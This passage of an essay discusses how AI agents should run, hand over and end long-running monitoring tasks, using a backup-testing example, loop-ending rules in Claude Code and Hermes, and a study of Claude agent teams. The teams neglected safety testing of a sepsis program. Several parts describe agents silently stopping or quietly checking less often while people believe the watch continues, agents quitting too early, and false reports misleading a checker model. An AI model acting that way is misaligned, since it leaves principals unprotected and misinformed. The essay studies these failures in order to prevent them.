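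Asking too often also causes problems. Askell and colleagues list unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks among the faults that make Claude annoying and less useful. OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything. A principal with that habit might approve ending an important watch without reading the request.

It is reasonable for the agent to make small, reversible changes by itself, such as using a cheaper session or moving a check by a few hours, but to ask before ending the watch. It can end the watch without asking if the principal has agreed to the reason in advance, such as a parcel's arrival.

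### Why a silent stop is worse than no watch

If the backup company had never set up a watch, its staff would know that nobody was testing the backups, and they might restore an old file now and then. That is partly why a fault would be noticed after 30 days. Once an agent takes over the testing, the staff have less reason to restore old files. Suppose a fault would then go unnoticed for 90 days if the agent stopped without telling anyone.

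| Situation | Average time a fault goes unnoticed | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tests daily | Half a day | $1.50 |
| There is no watch, and staff know it | 30 days | $60 |
| The agent has stopped, and staff don't know | 90 days | $180 |

A silent stop therefore costs $120 a day more than never starting. A short message would avoid that extra cost if staff go back to their old habits when they read it. Each day of watching saves $58.50 compared with no watch, so each day after a silent stop cancels the savings from about two days of watching. The company would have been better off without the agent if it had silently stopped for more than about a third of the time. The 90 days are an assumption, but any figure above 30 makes a silent stop worse than no watch.

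An agent can also partly stop a watch by checking less often. If it quietly switched from daily to monthly tests, it would save 48 cents a day on tests but raise the expected loss from $1 to $30 a day, while the company still believed the tests were daily.

Askell and colleagues write that when Claude decides to help with a task, it should either do its best or "make any ways in which it is failing to do so clear". It doesn't have to give its reasons, but it should be open about not helping. By this standard, the backup agent could decline to explain why it had stopped, but it would have to tell the company that the tests had ended. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a new section of the Model Spec from August 2026, titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

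Such rules apply only to what a model chooses to do. They don't help when a process crashes or a reply accidentally ends the loop, so the software also needs rules for how a watch ends.

### How two products end a loop

In Claude Code, a user can have the agent repeat a task without specifying an interval. Anthropic's documentation describes four rules that affect how long such a loop runs. Each rule prevents one error but allows another.

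| Rule | Error it guards against | Error it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| After each round, the model picks a delay of one minute to one hour, and the software prints the delay and the reason | Checking constantly, or waiting for hours without explanation | Missing an event shorter than the delay, or checking 24 times a day when once would do |
| The model can end the loop with an explicit stop command | Treating "nothing yet" as the end of the task | Giving the command too early |
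| If a round ends with neither a new delay nor a stop, the software wakes the model once more after about 20 minutes | Losing the watch through one oversight | Losing it through two oversights in a row |
| The loop expires after seven days, with one final run | Paying indefinitely for a forgotten loop | Ending a watch that the user still needs |

The fallback wakeup could make a large difference. Suppose the model has a 1% chance each round of forgetting to set a new delay. With hourly checks and no fallback, the loop would have only an 18% chance of lasting a week (0.99^168). If the loop ends only when the model forgets twice in a row, and the two lapses are independent, the chance is about 98%. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the second lapse may well have the same cause as the first, such as a long record that has crowded out the instructions.

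An explicit stop command can't correct a bad decision, so it wouldn't help an agent that gives up too early, as many did in the tests by Maldaner and colleagues.

The expiry limits the cost of the forgotten hourly loop to about $92. The agent can use the final run to tell the user that the watch is over, but a last message of "no change" would leave the user believing that it continued. Users can also believe a watch has stopped when it hasn't. In a background session, pressing Ctrl+C twice while the agent is idle only disconnects the user, and the loop keeps running unless the user presses Esc first.

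Nous Research's *Recurring Loops (/loop)* explains that its Hermes agent ends a loop by writing a set phrase on its own line when the task is finished or no longer matters. As in Claude Code, an ordinary progress report doesn't end the watch. The user can also set a maximum number of checks or state a condition for stopping. If there is a condition, a separate model checks each of the agent's replies against it, so the loop can end even if the agent doesn't notice that the condition is met. The agent can still end the loop too early by writing the set phrase, regardless of the separate model's result. Because that model relies on the agent's replies, a false report that the event has happened could also mislead it.

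Hermes pauses a loop after 100 wakeups rather than after a set number of days, and the user can resume it with one command. A loop that runs every two minutes reaches this limit in under three and a half hours. If the agent sets its own pace and nothing changes, the gap between wakeups doubles from one minute up to a maximum of 15, and the loop pauses after about a day. This limit controls spending more tightly than Claude Code's seven days, but it stops a quiet watch much sooner. The loop's status line shows why it paused, but the user has to look there to find out.

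ChatGPT limits forgotten tasks differently, by automatically pausing scheduled tasks if the user becomes inactive, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*. This saves money when the user has lost interest, but someone relying on the watch during a holiday may look just as inactive. OpenAI tells users to check for a paused task if an event-triggered one stops responding, but a user who expects months of silence would have no reason to check.

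### When a watch should come up for renewal

The square-root rule gives a rough expiry date for each watch. The "fault" is that the principal no longer needs the watch, and the "check" is a request to renew it. Suppose a request takes $10 worth of attention, a company stops needing a watch like the backup one about once in two years, and an unneeded watch wastes 50 cents a day. The best interval between requests is then √(2 × 10 × 730/0.5), or 171 days. The loop that costs $13.20 a day should come up for renewal after about three days if users need such loops for a week on average.

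If the principal doesn't answer the request, testing the backups for another day is worthwhile if there is even a 1% chance that the company still needs it. The expensive loop should stop, or at least move to a cheaper session. However, OpenAI requires every agreement with an assistant to include a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new agreement. For an important watch, the first renewal request should therefore go to more than one person, well before the timer runs out.

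### When several agents share a watch

If a company assigns several agents to the same watch to prevent lapses, each may leave the checking to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in teams of copies of the same Claude model. In one task, a manager and eight programmers built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to treat at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which mattered more.

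With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the program a single agent built. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and at most about five for the other two models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. An agent's safety when working alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of copies will behave.

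In the sepsis task, the Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to try the finished program on real data, so they found fewer of its failures. They were also less likely to try to fix the failures they found. Across the five models, differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so this doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. In the news task, these differences accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

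The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements and to name one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any part of the program. In the sepsis task, doing both raised the share of cases caught by 32 points over an ordinary team, compared with 26 for a lead alone and 15 for the document alone. In the news task, doing both raised the safety score by 8.5 points, while a lead alone made almost no difference. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety.

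The study used only Claude models, and its agents built software instead of keeping watch. But a similar loss of responsibility could easily make a shared watch worse than a single one. For example, an agent with sole responsibility might have a 95% chance of making a check. If three agents shared the job and each had an independent 50% chance, at least one would check only 87.5% of the time. A company that wants a second watcher could give each of the two agents a complete watch of its own. If each had an independent 95% chance of checking, at least one would check 99.75% of the time. For a single shared watch, the study suggests naming one agent to lead it, with permission to run any test and alert anyone who needs to know.

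A handover can also leave nobody watching, if the old watcher thinks the new one has started while the new one is waiting for the old one to finish. The old watcher should continue until a test event has reached the principal through the new one. For the backups, each day of overlap costs 50 cents. Any limits on the old watcher also apply to the new one. OpenAI requires an assistant that delegates work to ensure that its delegates keep to the same limits and obey later changes, including an order to stop. Otherwise, a principal could call off a watch and still pay for the copies.

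### What a watch order should contain

Most disputes about who may end a watch are easier to settle before the watch starts. OpenAI suggests recording an assistant's limits in a structured form that software can enforce, with fields such as the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. A watch order also needs to describe what the agent is watching for and the consequences of a delay. The order for the backups might look like this.

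| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | A copy of the customer database can't be restored |
| Method | One test restore a day, and a repeat on another machine if it fails |
| Stakes | $2,000 for each day a fault goes undetected |
| Who relies on it | The engineers, who no longer run their own tests |
| Budget | $20 a month for tests |
| Renewal | Ask the operations manager every six months |
| If nobody answers | Ask the deputy, and keep testing for another 60 days |
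| Expiry | 60 days after an unanswered renewal request |
| Changes the agent may make alone | Test up to twice as often or half as often, within the budget, and report the change |
| Who may end the watch early | The operations manager |

The agent can use the entry for the stakes to recalculate the interval if a test starts to take more or fewer resources. The list of people who rely on the watch also shows the agent whom to notify when it ends.

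### What a closing report should contain

Suppose that the operations manager calls off the watch after 400 days without giving a reason. The agent should stop, even if it disagrees, and send a report to the manager and the engineers with the following information:

- **Ending:** The watch ended at 9 a.m. on 5 March on the operations manager's instructions.
- **What the tests covered:** Of 400 daily test restores of the customer database, 396 finished, and none found a fault. The last successful restore was at 2 a.m. that day.
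- **What they did not cover:** Four tests timed out. The agent never tested the archive, and it didn't check whether any customer records were missing from the copies.
- **Remaining risk:** The estimated chance of a new fault is about 1 in 1,400 per day. If a fault would go unnoticed for 30 days, the expected loss is about $43 a day.
- **Who watches now:** Nobody. The 30-day figure assumes that the engineers start restoring files occasionally again.

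The manager can use the estimate of the remaining risk to reconsider, and the engineers can see from the last item that they are responsible for the testing again. "No problems found" would also be true, but a reader could easily think it meant that the backups were safe and the agent was still testing them.

If the agent itself proposes to stop, it should send the report before its last planned check and keep watching, within its budget, until someone with the authority to end the watch replies. If the engineers haven't opened the email, they still believe the agent is testing the backups.
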